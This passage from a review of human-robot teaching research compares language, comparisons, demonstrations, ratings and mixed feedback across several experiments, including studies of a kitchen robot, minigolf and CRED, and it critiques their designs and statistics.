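Before participants gave feedback, the researchers trained the space on 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about the three features that mattered in the task: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and how well it picked up the spoon. The instructions suggested one sentence for each feature: "move faster," "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon." The experiment shows what people can teach with language after someone has prepared the robot for the topic. It doesn't show what would happen if a participant cared about something else, such as the noise of the arm.

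Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the same experiment in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* and acknowledge this limit. They note that the method can't yet handle feedback about objects missing from the training data, and that people often speak more vaguely, as in "Be careful around that stove."

The robot chose trajectories at random for both methods, which put comparisons at a disadvantage. Comparing a random pair often teaches little. Random selection wastes some comments too, but a person can nearly always find something to improve in a single trajectory. The robot had to identify the best of just 32 trajectories, which takes five bits of information, and 20 well-chosen comparisons could in principle provide several times that. Neither the experiments with people nor the simulations in the two papers tested language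 against comparisons that the robot had chosen actively.

The same ten people had just used the language system in another study, where they commented on a trajectory and watched the robot respond with a new one, for up to ten rounds. That practice may have made them faster at writing comments, and seeing the robot act on their words may have raised their opinion of the system. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier study may have introduced some bias.

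Participants judged for themselves whether the robot had succeeded. This is reasonable when people teach their own preferences, but their standards can change, as with Pepper's star ratings. For language, the average rating dropped between the fifth and tenth answers. Hirota and colleagues suggest that this was chance, or that people were more lenient after watching only five trajectories. Such leniency would have favoured language at the first rating, because people who made comparisons had already watched ten trajectories by then.

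The participants were also far from typical users. On average they were 24 years old and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5. They may be better than most people at guessing which sentences a robot can use.

### Choosing which trajectory to show

Hirota and colleagues extended active querying to language. Their robot uses the information-gain rule described earlier to look for a trajectory where it can't predict the person's comment but estimates that the person will be sure of it.

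In the cup task, the straight path is a poor choice because everyone whose ratio of laptop weight to speed weight is above 2/3 will ask the robot to stay farther from the laptop. Someone with a ratio of 1 will make the same request as someone with a ratio of 5. The narrow detour is better because people with a ratio above 2 will ask for more distance, people with a ratio below 2/3 will ask for more speed, and anyone in between will be satisfied.

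In simulations, the robot learned faster with active querying than with random trajectories. Ten people then tried both versions on the kitchen robot, with 20 comments each. Half started with active querying and half with random trajectories. Active querying scored 8.3% higher in the survey, but people's ratings of the robot's trajectories over the session did not differ significantly between the two versions (p ≈ 0.33).

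A study of this size can reliably detect only very large effects. The method also had little room to improve on random selection, because 20 random trajectories out of 32 already include most of the useful ones. The paper concludes that the result demonstrates the method's effectiveness, but these ratings can't support so strong a claim. A fairer test would use hundreds of trajectories, as the simulations did.

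### Letting a language model ask the questions

In the kitchen experiment, people had to decide what to comment on. Li and colleagues instead used a language model to ask people about things they might not have thought to mention, a method they call generative active task elicitation. They tested three versions in the preregistered experiment described in the section on ease. People labelled examples written by the model, answered yes-or-no questions, or answered open-ended questions such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. The model generated each new question using all the previous answers.

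The alternatives were writing a paragraph and, for articles only, labelling existing examples. One group labelled news articles picked at random from a collection of 160,000. Another labelled articles that a program had picked from 15 clusters to cover a range of topics.

| How people taught | Articles to read | When stealing bread is acceptable | Valid email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled random articles | 30 | – | – |
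| Labelled varied articles | 31 | – | – |
| Wrote a paragraph | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelled examples by the model | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Answered yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answered open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

Each person had up to five minutes, so the experiment compares what they could teach in the same time limit. They then gave yes-or-no answers to new cases, and the language model GPT-4 predicted these answers from what they had written or labelled. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. For each minute, the researchers measured how much higher this score was than GPT-4's score without any information about the person. A method therefore scored higher if it gave GPT-4 useful information in the first minute than if it gave the same information in the fifth.

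For articles, all three versions predicted people's answers better than labels on existing articles did, and open-ended questions did particularly well. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that language teaches more than labelling. For the other two subjects, people labelled only examples that the language model had written.

Yes-or-no questions did better than a written paragraph for all three topics, though the difference was not significant for moral judgements. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be chance, but some people also described rules they then didn't follow.

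In the version of their paper published in 2025, Li and colleagues emphasise open-ended questions instead. They report that these did better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written paragraphs for moral judgements. With about 30 people in each group, an experiment will miss a medium-sized difference more than half the time, so the similar results for moral judgements don't mean the methods were equally good.

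The 2023 version also reports a second measure, which checks only whether GPT-4 gave higher probabilities to cases the person accepted than to cases they rejected. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, but their gains over no information were smaller, more variable and harder to establish as statistically significant. Some of the improvement on the main measure may have come from GPT-4's confidence being better calibrated, rather than from it getting better at telling accepted cases from rejected ones.

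An answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, the same as a label. The answer to "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" can still teach more than a label on one article about yoga, because it applies to a whole category. Someone who rejects the yoga article might dislike yoga, health or that particular website. The advantage of language here comes partly from the question. But people could add explanations to any answer, and some did, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

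Questions can also help because people don't notice what they have left out. After writing a paragraph about their preferences in articles, people rated how well it covered them at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but this fell to 3.9 after they saw the test articles. For moral judgements, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People said the model's questions raised new considerations more often for moral judgements and email addresses than for articles, which have fewer unusual cases.

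A language model's questions might also change people's views instead of revealing them. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. People who had answered the model's questions accepted about the same cases as people who had written a paragraph. The test was meaningful because people disagreed about many of the cases. The disagreement averaged 0.77 bits per case, equivalent to a split of roughly 77% to 23%.

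GPT-4 was the learner for every method, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate algorithms. But a language model probably makes better use of an explanation than of a list of labels, so a program designed to learn from labels might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also did not count the time people spent waiting for the model to write its questions, so the real advantage per minute was smaller. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The advantage could grow or shrink with newer models, which may ask better questions but may also make better use of a vague paragraph.

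### Three ways to set the same five weights

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compared demonstrations, comparisons and language as ways to set the same reward weights. A simulated robot had to find objects in a house. Its reward was a weighted sum of five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The researchers trained the robot with many random sets of weights, which it received as an input, so it could change its behaviour immediately when the weights changed. Learning a person's preferences then only meant finding five numbers that add up to 1.

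Each feedback type had its own way of finding them:

- For a demonstration, a program searched for the weights under which the robot would most probably have taken the same actions as the person.
- For comparisons, it searched for the weights that best explained the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. People compared either two trajectories or two groups, where each group showed the robot's behaviour under one set of weights.
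- For language, ChatGPT read an instruction and wrote down the weights.

People taught the robot how to behave in five situations, such as looking for something at midnight without waking a child. The researchers compared the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets have the same proportions. Other participants read a situation and saw two trajectories, one meant for that situation and one for another. The win rate is the share of cases in which they preferred the trajectory meant for that situation, so guessing gives 50%.

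| Feedback | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of two trajectories | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| 1 instruction | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Groups of two did best on both measures. People watched 100 trajectories in each of the three comparison conditions, so this advantage did not come from seeing more of the robot's behaviour. Ordinary comparisons took 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.90. The paper describes the best win rate as 17.8% higher than the worst, a difference of 9.8 percentage points, and gives no confidence intervals for the win rates.

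The similarities are less impressive than they look. In the paper's sample answers, the weights are typically 0.6 for one objective and 0.1 for each of the others. If the experts' weights were similar, a robot that had learned nothing and weighted all five objectives equally would score 0.71. The demonstration did no better than this, the instruction did worse, and fifty ordinary comparisons did much worse. The comparisons also produced the most concentrated weights. The program seems to have put almost all the weight on one objective, and often on the wrong one.

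Language came second on win rate despite its low similarity, but it had an advantage on that measure. The test instructions restated the situations almost word for word, and the judges read the same situations when they chose between trajectories. People who gave demonstrations had to turn the situation into movements, which could lose some of its meaning.

ChatGPT might have done better with a more accurate prompt. In two of the six worked examples that Hwang and colleagues tried giving it, the explanation says that safety matters most, but the answer puts the 0.6 in fifth place, which is the position for inspecting objects in the prompt's order. These misplaced numbers may be why adding the examples lowered the similarity from 0.61 to 0.48 when ChatGPT also reasoned step by step. The results in the table come from the version without examples.

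Language was a much faster way to teach this robot. One instruction takes seconds to write, while people had to watch 100 trajectories to achieve a win rate five points higher. But some of what the robot learned came from ChatGPT rather than the person. An instruction to avoid waking a child doesn't mention collisions, so ChatGPT had to supply the knowledge that bumping into furniture makes noise. This works when a preference follows from common sense. If someone wanted the robot to explore the house noisily at midnight, ChatGPT could not guess that, and they would have to say so or show it through their choices.

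## What happens when people can use several forms of feedback?

People who can use several types of feedback usually do, and their choice depends on how well the robot is doing. It is less clear whether robots learn better from a mixture than from a single type. In a minigolf experiment, robots whose teachers had six extra tools hit the hole three times as often, but some of those tools controlled the robot directly instead of teaching it. The best evidence that variety itself helps comes from simulated teachers.

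### What people choose

*Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) studied 58 people teaching a simulated robot arm three reaching tasks. They could divide a limited feedback budget between giving demonstrations and evaluating what the robot did. They tended to evaluate earlier in the session and demonstrate later. The study also found signs that gender may influence how people teach, but the paper describes all these results as preliminary.

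DemPref uses roughly the opposite order, with demonstrations first and judgements of the robot's behaviour afterwards. Starting with demonstrations can make later ratings more informative. If 95% of a robot's early attempts fail, a good-or-bad rating carries at most 0.29 bits on average, because a "bad" rating is expected. If a demonstration improves the robot until half its attempts succeed, a rating can carry a full bit. But people may also have a good reason to wait, since they can see what the robot gets wrong before they use part of their budget on a demonstration. Researchers would have to assign people to each order to find out which works better.

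People also switch types of feedback in response to the robot. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle had people teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed. An instruction gives the right action, so it works like a demonstration of a single step. Most participants (89.5%) used both methods, and their choices depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it had learned. In a conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), they also report that people's growing trust in the robot affected their choices.

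*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at what people do after a robot makes a mistake. Online participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two of them, the robot added the right ingredient. In the other four, it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods. One group of 32 people chose between rating the robot good or bad and giving it an instruction such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another group of 30 typed whatever feedback they liked. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

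| | Choosing between ratings and instructions | Typing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Type or length of feedback | More instructions after errors, more ratings after successes | Longer comments after errors |
| Part of the video marked | Shorter after errors | Shorter after errors, but weaker evidence |
| Time spent teaching | Longer after errors | No significant difference |

The available options partly determined the first result. A robot that has just added the lettuce correctly needs no instruction, so "none" was the only suitable choice. The p-values are also probably too small, for the same reason as in the tile study.

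The dishwasher pods are an exception. Participants considered this the worst error, yet they used ratings more often for it than for the other errors. One participant explained that the problem was the robot's lack of knowledge about what belongs in a salad, not its movements. A list of movements could not teach it that. People therefore chose a type of feedback to suit the kind of mistake as well as its severity.

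People who could choose how to give feedback still left out information the robot needed. Many typed comments described an error, such as spilling the onions, without saying how to avoid it. A few people encouraged the robot after it had failed, much as some of Pepper's teachers gave generous star ratings. A program that scores comments by how positive they are could wrongly count this encouragement as approval.

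A robot can learn from which type of feedback a person chooses. Suppose people give an instruction after 70% of failures and 30% of successes, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for failure and success. Receiving an instruction raises the probability that it failed to 70%, before it interprets the words. A robot that assumes the person was assigned a feedback type ignores this information. However, Huang and colleagues used prerecorded videos and offered only two structured types, so people might choose differently when they can also give demonstrations or when the robot learns as they teach.

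### Minigolf with six extra tools

Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, tested whether more types of feedback lead to better learning. They recruited 33 German speakers who had no experience with the robot or its learning algorithm, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone taught a Kinova robot arm to hit a golf ball into a hole in one stroke. The ball always started in the same place, and a shot that touched the edge of the course didn't count.

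Each robot started from the same poor demonstration of a forward swing. It then made two movements in each of 40 rounds, and the person clicked a heart next to any movement they preferred. The 15 people in the first group could only click hearts and replay the movements. The 18 people in the second group had the hearts and six additional options.

The researchers call the hearts a preference, but people could give a heart to both movements or to neither. A movement with a heart got a reward of 100, and one without got −100. Each round therefore amounted to two good-or-bad ratings, which can carry up to two bits of information, rather than one comparison, which can carry at most one.

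The table shows what each addition did and how much people used it. Saving a movement and returning to it count as one addition.

| Addition | Effect on the robot | People who used it | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a movement as a guide | Next movements stay close to it | 56% | 18% |
| Mark a movement to avoid | The movement gets a larger penalty | 94% | 23% |
| Exploration slider | Movements vary more or less between attempts | 81% | 26% |
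| Speed slider | All movements become faster or slower | 94% | 12% |
| Save a movement | The robot stores it and treats it as a guide | 88% | 17% |
| Return to the saved movement | The robot starts again from it and discards other feedback | 50% | 4% |
| Demonstrate by moving the arm | The robot starts again from the demonstration and discards earlier feedback | 25% | 1% |

Beierling and colleagues call the second addition a correction, but nobody changed the movement, so it is closer to a very low rating.

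Only two people completed a demonstration. Others opened the demonstration screen and then stopped. The researchers suggest that moving the arm took effort, the robot may have intimidated people, and participants may not have understood what a demonstration would add. People had ranked demonstrating first in the lunar lander experiment, but there they only had to fly the lander with a keyboard. Demonstrations would have been useful with the robot arm too, since the researchers report that someone could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements with a strategy that included them.

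The second group's robots did much better:

| | Hearts only | Hearts and six additions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hits in 80 movements | 8.3 | 25.6 | 0.001 |
| Median hits | 5 | 26.5 | |
| Average attempts until the first hit | 34.6 | 17.6 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with the system (1–5) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.02 |

The advantage in hits is large, as the test result implies that a randomly chosen person from the second group would beat one from the first about 84% of the time. The usage percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, and the test statistics for hits also fit a group of 16, so the figures seem to leave out two of the 18 people. This probably doesn't change the main conclusion, because the p-value would be about 0.02 even if the two missing people had scored fewer hits than everyone in the first group.

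### Did variety help, or more control?

The second group had more types of feedback than the first, could give more feedback in each round, and could change settings that the first group couldn't. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three advantages.

The speed slider is the clearest example. A slow stroke may leave the ball short of the hole. People in the second group could speed up every movement at once, whereas people in the first had to wait for the robot to try a harder stroke. The slider changed the movements after the algorithm had generated them, so the robot learned nothing about speed. Higher speed went with slightly more hits (a correlation of 0.24).

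The exploration slider also affects the score without necessarily improving what the robot has learned. Suppose two robots learn the same good stroke and both first hit the hole on movement 20. One teacher turns exploration down, and that robot succeeds on 60% of the remaining 60 movements, for 36 more hits. The other robot keeps varying the stroke and succeeds on 15%, for nine more. A fairer test would have each robot repeat its average movement at the end, with exploration switched off. The number of attempts until the first hit is less sensitive to this problem, and the groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

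Less exploration was also correlated with more hits (−0.21), but this doesn't show that reducing exploration caused more hits. People had good reason to turn exploration down after a hit, so the correlation may partly reflect hits leading to less exploration.

The learning rule explains some of the other results. To choose its next movements, the robot averages the earlier ones and then adds random variation. Leaving aside an adjustment for marked movements, it weights each one by

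weight ∝ exp(−10 × (best reward − this reward) / (best reward − worst reward))

Suppose someone liked a movement in the last round, and in this round likes one of two movements and dislikes the other. The older movement's reward fades from 100 to 90, so it counts 61% as much as the newly liked one. If the person also marks the new movement as a guide, its reward rises to 150 and the older one's fades to 50. The older movement then counts only 2% as much, so marking a guide is a strong instruction to stay close to one movement.

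Marking a movement to avoid has almost no effect. A disliked movement already has a negligible weight, about 1/22,000 of the best one's, and the mark, which also multiplies the exponent by 1.3, reduces this to about 1/440,000. Because every weight is positive, the mark can't push the average away from a bad movement, only bring that movement's influence closer to zero. Nearly everyone used this button, and it accounted for almost a quarter of all uses, but it can't have contributed much to the second group's success.

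People's opinions of the additions didn't match these effects well. They ranked guides and speed highest and exploration lowest, and several said exploration wasn't useful. Marking a guide had no significant correlation with hits, but Beierling and colleagues point out that its effect may come after the attempt they measured. They suggest explaining more clearly what each tool does, particularly exploration and demonstration, whose effects are hard to see in advance.

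The experiment shows that this collection of tools helped people succeed at this task. To find out whether variety helped, researchers could give the speed and exploration sliders to both groups and let only one use guides, demonstrations and saved movements. They would also need to give both groups the same limit on inputs or time. Even then, the experiment would show only how well the robot learned one stroke. As with Pepper, the algorithm changed the movement directly and never learned a reward function.

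### One training rule for three types

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences*, the study of whole systems described in the section on fair comparisons, did have robots learn a reward. Its method, by Mehta and Losey, turns every piece of feedback into comparisons between a trajectory that the person produced or chose and some alternatives:

| Feedback | The robot learns to score | Higher than |
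|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The whole demonstrated path | Slightly bent copies of it |
| Correction | The corrected part of the path | The robot's original version of that part, and slightly bent copies of the correction |
| Comparison | The chosen trajectory | The rejected trajectory |

For each pair, the error is

error = −ln P(better trajectory over alternative)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability with β = 1. If the learned reward scores a demonstration and its bent copy equally, P is 0.5 and the error is 0.69. If it scores the demonstration two points higher, the error falls to 0.13. If it scores the copy two points higher, the error rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce

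total error = demonstration error + correction error + comparison error

The designer can give one type more influence by making more alternatives for it.

The reward function is a small neural network, so the designer doesn't have to list features such as distance from a laptop in advance. The robot trains three of these networks on the same feedback. It chooses comparisons with the information-gain rule, which here favours pairs that the networks confidently rank in different orders. After each piece of feedback, it retrains the networks, then searches for the trajectory with the highest average score.

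Using only nearby alternatives avoids the shelf problem from the first section, because the robot never treats a distant path as one the person rejected. But it also means the robot treats a demonstration or correction as better than small changes in any direction, so someone who pushes the arm only halfway to where they want it will teach the robot that halfway is best. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences* gives a similar example, in which a person can't reach across a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. The researchers suggest that comparisons could reveal the mistake, because the same person can still recognise a trajectory that goes all the way, but leave this to future work.

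### What the study with people compared

Fifteen people taught a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to a table, five to keep its distance from the user, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used all four algorithms in varied order and gave each of them six pieces of feedback:

| Algorithm | Feedback from each person |
|---|---|
| The unified method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
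| Behavioural cloning | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |

The unified method's lower regret can't simply be credited to its mixture of feedback, because the Atari method also learns from a mixture and had higher regret on every task. Mehta and Losey attribute the Atari method's poor results to having too little data. They also fixed how many pieces of each type of feedback people gave, so the experiment didn't test what feedback people would choose to give.

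In the survey, participants rated the unified method higher than any other algorithm on whether it had learned the task. They would also rather use it again than the Atari method or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, though not significantly more than behavioural cloning. Speed may explain some of this, since teaching took about ten minutes with the unified method and behavioural cloning, and more than 15 with the other two.

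The survey provided no evidence that people enjoy variety. When participants said whether they liked showing different types of feedback or preferred to repeat one, their answers did not differ significantly between the algorithms. They also did not find it significantly easier to give feedback to the unified method. With 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

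### Mixtures with simulated teachers

Mehta and Losey compared mixtures of feedback types with single types, but only with simulated teachers. They ran seven versions of their own algorithm on two tasks, carrying a cup close to a table and keeping it away from a laptop. Three versions used a single type of feedback, three used a pair of types, and one used all three. The comparison was fair in one respect, because each version received six pieces of feedback, divided equally among its types.

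The version with all three types of feedback had significantly lower regret than each of the other six. All seven used the same algorithm and the same number of pieces of feedback, so neither explains the difference. Variety seems to have helped because each type provides different information. A demonstration outlines the whole task, a correction fixes one part of it, and a comparison ranks complete attempts.

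The timing of the feedback also mattered. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, comparisons alone and two of the pairs. The researchers explain that the robot received all the demonstrations before it updated its reward, but updated it after every correction, so each new correction could address a remaining mistake. Timing can't fully explain the mixture's success, since the mixture also beat six corrections, but it partly explains the low score for demonstrations.

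The simulated teachers knew the true reward and chose their feedback to maximise it. They didn't get tired, press the wrong button or forget how a feedback type worked. The simulation also didn't account for the time each type takes, so the mixture might lose its advantage if people had a fixed amount of time.

The choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of feedback types. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people with different rewards, who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref did better than their method when it had all three features that the rewards depended on. When one feature was missing, DemPref did worse than their method, and its performance declined as it received more comparisons, because it treated every answer as information about the two features it had.

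*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated robot to study a mixture of instructions and evaluations like the one Chi and Malle observed. A program taught the robot to cross a grid of coloured squares and reach a goal while staying out of prohibited rooms. At each step, the program gave either the correct action or a score for what the robot had done, and the researchers varied the proportions. More instruction tended to keep the robot out of prohibited rooms, and more evaluation tended to help it reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation, although the differences were modest.

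The simulated teacher switched between the two types of feedback at random. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that real teachers might do better because they switch for a reason. The salad experiment makes this plausible, but such switching could also bias the ratings. If people mostly instruct after errors and evaluate after successes, the robot will receive few bad ratings, and an algorithm that assumes the ratings reflect typical behaviour may overestimate the robot's performance.

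### Letting the robot choose the type

The robot, rather than the person, can choose the type of feedback. INQUIRE, an active querying algorithm that Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues presented in 2022, finds the most informative query of each type and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The designer can also assign a penalty to each type, so that the robot asks for a demanding one only when the expected information justifies the effort.

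The type of feedback a robot requests can depend on whether it maximizes information per query or per minute. Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. A demonstration takes 60 seconds and narrows the eight down to two, which is two bits of information. A well-chosen comparison takes 20 seconds and halves the number that remain, which is one bit. If the robot maximizes information per query, it asks for a demonstration and then a comparison, and finds the right reward in 80 seconds. If it maximizes information per minute, it asks for three comparisons and finishes in 60 seconds, because comparisons provide three bits a minute and the demonstration only two.

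Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with simulated teachers. To choose the type of feedback well, a robot also needs to know how reliable people are with each type, which is why fitting β helped the robot in the tile study. But the tile study didn't test whether a robot that chooses the type of feedback learns more than one whose teacher chooses.

In machine teaching, the teacher already knows the reward and selects the feedback that will lead the learner to it most efficiently. Larian and colleagues applied this to several types of computed feedback and found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than the other types when feedback was scarce. But the 58 people with a limited budget tended to save their demonstrations for later, and most of the minigolf teachers never completed one.

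These findings suggest that a robot should sometimes ask for a demonstration, because people may not think to offer one or may not know how much it would help. But if the robot always chooses the type of feedback, it can't learn from the person's choice of type. The participant who rated the dishwasher pods "bad" had decided that no instruction about movement would help. If the robot had insisted on an instruction, it would have been told to move its gripper and might never have learned that dishwasher pods aren't food. The robot could instead suggest a type and let the person use another. Researchers could then also measure how often people disagree with the suggestion.

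## Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments disagree partly because they differ in how hard each feedback type is to give, what the learner already knows, what counts as the budget, how well researchers implemented each type, and which outcome they measured. Each of these differences has changed a result in at least one study with real people. But nobody has repeated two conflicting studies with only one difference removed, so these differences are plausible but unconfirmed explanations for any particular conflict.

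In this table, "assigned" means that the researchers set the goal, and "own" means that people taught what they themselves wanted.

| Study | Task | Types compared | People | Reward | Held equal | Measured | Came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Lunar lander, captions | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | 144 | Assigned | Number of answers | Effort, confidence | None, but marking came last |
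| Tile study | Crossing coloured tiles | Demonstrations, comparisons | 7 | Assigned | Number | Regret | Not tested |
| Palan and colleagues | Reaching with an arm | 5 demonstrations, or 1 and 15 comparisons | 15 | Assigned | Performance with a simulated teacher | People's verdict on the robot | The mixture |
| Hindemith and colleagues | Cup-and-ball | Stars, choices | 30 | Assigned | Maximum attempts | Catches | Choices |
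| White and colleagues | Simulated running, swimming, backflip | Ratings, choices | 20 | Assigned | Time | Robot's performance | Ratings, without a significance test |
| Wilde and colleagues | Serving a drink | Slider, choices | 32 | Own | Number | Predicted answers, satisfaction | Slider on prediction only |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Simulated hopping | Groups, pairs | 10 | Assigned | Time | True reward | Groups, possibly by chance |
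| Kitchen experiment | Fetching a spoon | Language, comparisons | 10 | Own | Number | Ratings of the robot's path | Language |
| Li and colleagues | Articles, morals, email addresses | Answers to questions, labels, a paragraph | 388 | Own | Time limit | Predicted answers | Answers to questions, mostly |
| Sumers and colleagues | Collecting shapes | Language, demonstrations | 492 pairs | Assigned | Number of rounds | Learner's grasp of the rule | Language, if teachers saw the features |
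| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translation | Marking, correcting | 10 | Assigned | Number of sentences | Translation quality | Neither |
| Beierling and colleagues | Minigolf | Hearts, or hearts and six tools | 33 | Assigned | Number of movements | Hits | Hearts and tools |
| Mehta and Losey | Carrying, scooping | A mixture, demonstrations, another mixture | 15 | Assigned | Number | Regret | The first mixture |

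Few experiments in the table replicate one another. Hindemith et al. and White et al. both compared ratings with choices and got opposite results, but they used different robots, algorithms, budgets and measures.

### How hard is each type to give?

People who flew the lunar lander with four keyboard commands ranked demonstrating first out of four feedback types. In the minigolf experiment, where demonstrating meant guiding a real robot arm, only two people completed a demonstration. The difference in controls is the obvious explanation, but people whose minigolf robot was improving also had a good reason not to demonstrate, because a demonstration made the robot discard all earlier feedback.

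None of the studies in the table isolated the effect of the controls. That would require running one task with both easy and hard controls, and comparing demonstrations with another type of feedback under each. The tile study made demonstrations hard on purpose but had no easy version, and the participants in *How to Train Your Robots?* tried three kinds of control but gave only demonstrations.

There is better evidence that the results depend on what the teacher can see. When Sumers and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from teachers, language became much less effective, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. The task and the learner's display stayed the same, so the change to the teacher's display must have caused the difference.

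### What does the learner already know?

Language did well in the kitchen experiment, but the researchers had already trained the robot on 496 sentences about the features that mattered. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* shows that language can do badly with a different learner. Its researchers trained several methods on participants' typed corrections and experts' demonstrations. Their own method, FLEX, kept performing well after learning the assigned reward, but the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated in their rewards.

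Irrelevant features do harm because a few demonstrations can't rule them out. If the paths that avoid the laptop also happen to pass far from a bowl, a robot with a feature for the bowl may learn that the bowl matters. FLEX can remove such a feature after a later correction, whereas a method that only adds features keeps it.

A researcher who tested language with one of the rival methods might conclude that further corrections make a robot worse, although the same kind of corrections would look effective with FLEX. However, this experiment compared learners rather than feedback types. Nobody has varied how much a robot knows about language and checked at what point comparisons start to teach it more, so this explanation of the kitchen result is plausible but untested.

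### What counts as the budget?

Suppose a demonstration gives the robot 3 bits of information and takes 60 seconds, while a comparison gives 0.8 bits and takes 12 seconds. These numbers are invented.

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Information per query | 3 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Information per minute | 3 bits | 4 bits |

Demonstrations do better than comparisons when everyone answers the same number of queries, but worse when everyone teaches for the same amount of time. If each comparison took more than 16 seconds, demonstrations would do better in both cases. This calculation assumes that each new answer is as informative as the last, which is rarely true for long.

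The result also depends on whether researchers count the time spent waiting for the computer. Palan and colleagues' participants waited about 45 seconds for it to generate each comparison. Adding this wait to our example brings a comparison to 57 seconds and cuts its information to 0.84 bits a minute, so the wait alone would make demonstrations more informative per minute. Demonstrations can also be much quicker than in our example. People guiding a real robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* averaged between 14.6 and 17.3 seconds per demonstration.

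In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, which used real feedback, the result depended on how the budget was set. Marking errors and correcting them tied when each got the same number of sentences, but marking was ahead when each took roughly the same effort. Both comparisons used data from the same annotators and the same measure, so only the budget changed the result.

The budget may also explain why Kompatscher and colleagues found that groups did better than pairs in equal time, since the advantage was no longer significant in simulations with equal numbers of preferences.

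But the budget can't explain the conflict over ratings and choices. Hindemith and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum number of attempts, which allowed twice as many star ratings as choices. White and colleagues allowed half an hour for each method, and people gave 1.6 ratings for every choice. Ratings therefore had the larger relative budget in Hindemith and colleagues' experiment, where they did worse than choices. More likely explanations are the difference in algorithms and the fact that Pepper's teachers had not seen a successful movement.

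### How well did the researchers implement each type?

Comparisons did worse than language in the kitchen experiment, where the robot picked the pairs at random. In *Promptable Behaviors*, whether comparisons beat language depended on the kind of comparison. An instruction led to a higher win rate than 50 ordinary comparisons but a lower one than 25 comparisons between groups of two.

*CRED* measures how much the choice of comparisons matters. The method chooses each one as follows:

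1. The robot draws many possible sets of reward weights from its current beliefs and keeps the ones that differ most.
2. It plans the best path for each set.
3. It calculates how much it expects to learn from each pair of these paths and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats the planning in other imagined layouts, for example with the objects moved around the table, and searches for the layout that gives the most informative pair.

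Twenty-five people used this method and two others to teach assigned rewards. In the tabletop task the robot had to avoid carrying coffee over electronics, and in the delivery task it had to avoid asphalt roads. Each person answered six comparisons per task with each method. The table gives the median correlation between the learned and assigned rewards.

| How the robot chose the comparisons | Tabletop | Delivery |
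|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in random layouts | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Its current best guess, with random variations | 0.51 | 0.38 |

A demonstration method that reached 0.85 on the tabletop task would do worse than CRED's comparisons but better than the other two comparison methods. A researcher could therefore find that either demonstrations or comparisons work better, depending on which comparison method they chose to test against.

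CRED's advantage was significant in every case except the gap between 0.97 and 0.75. That seems odd for such a large gap, but a few people for whom the method failed could explain it, and the researchers mention outliers. We calculate that if four of the 25 people did worse with CRED, each by a wider margin than any of the other 21 did better, the test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

In simulation, random paths in random layouts competed well with CRED on the delivery task. These paths did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features, but people found them harder to judge. A simulated teacher can score any path instantly, so a simulation can make questions that confuse people look good.

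#### The same demonstrations, better or worse

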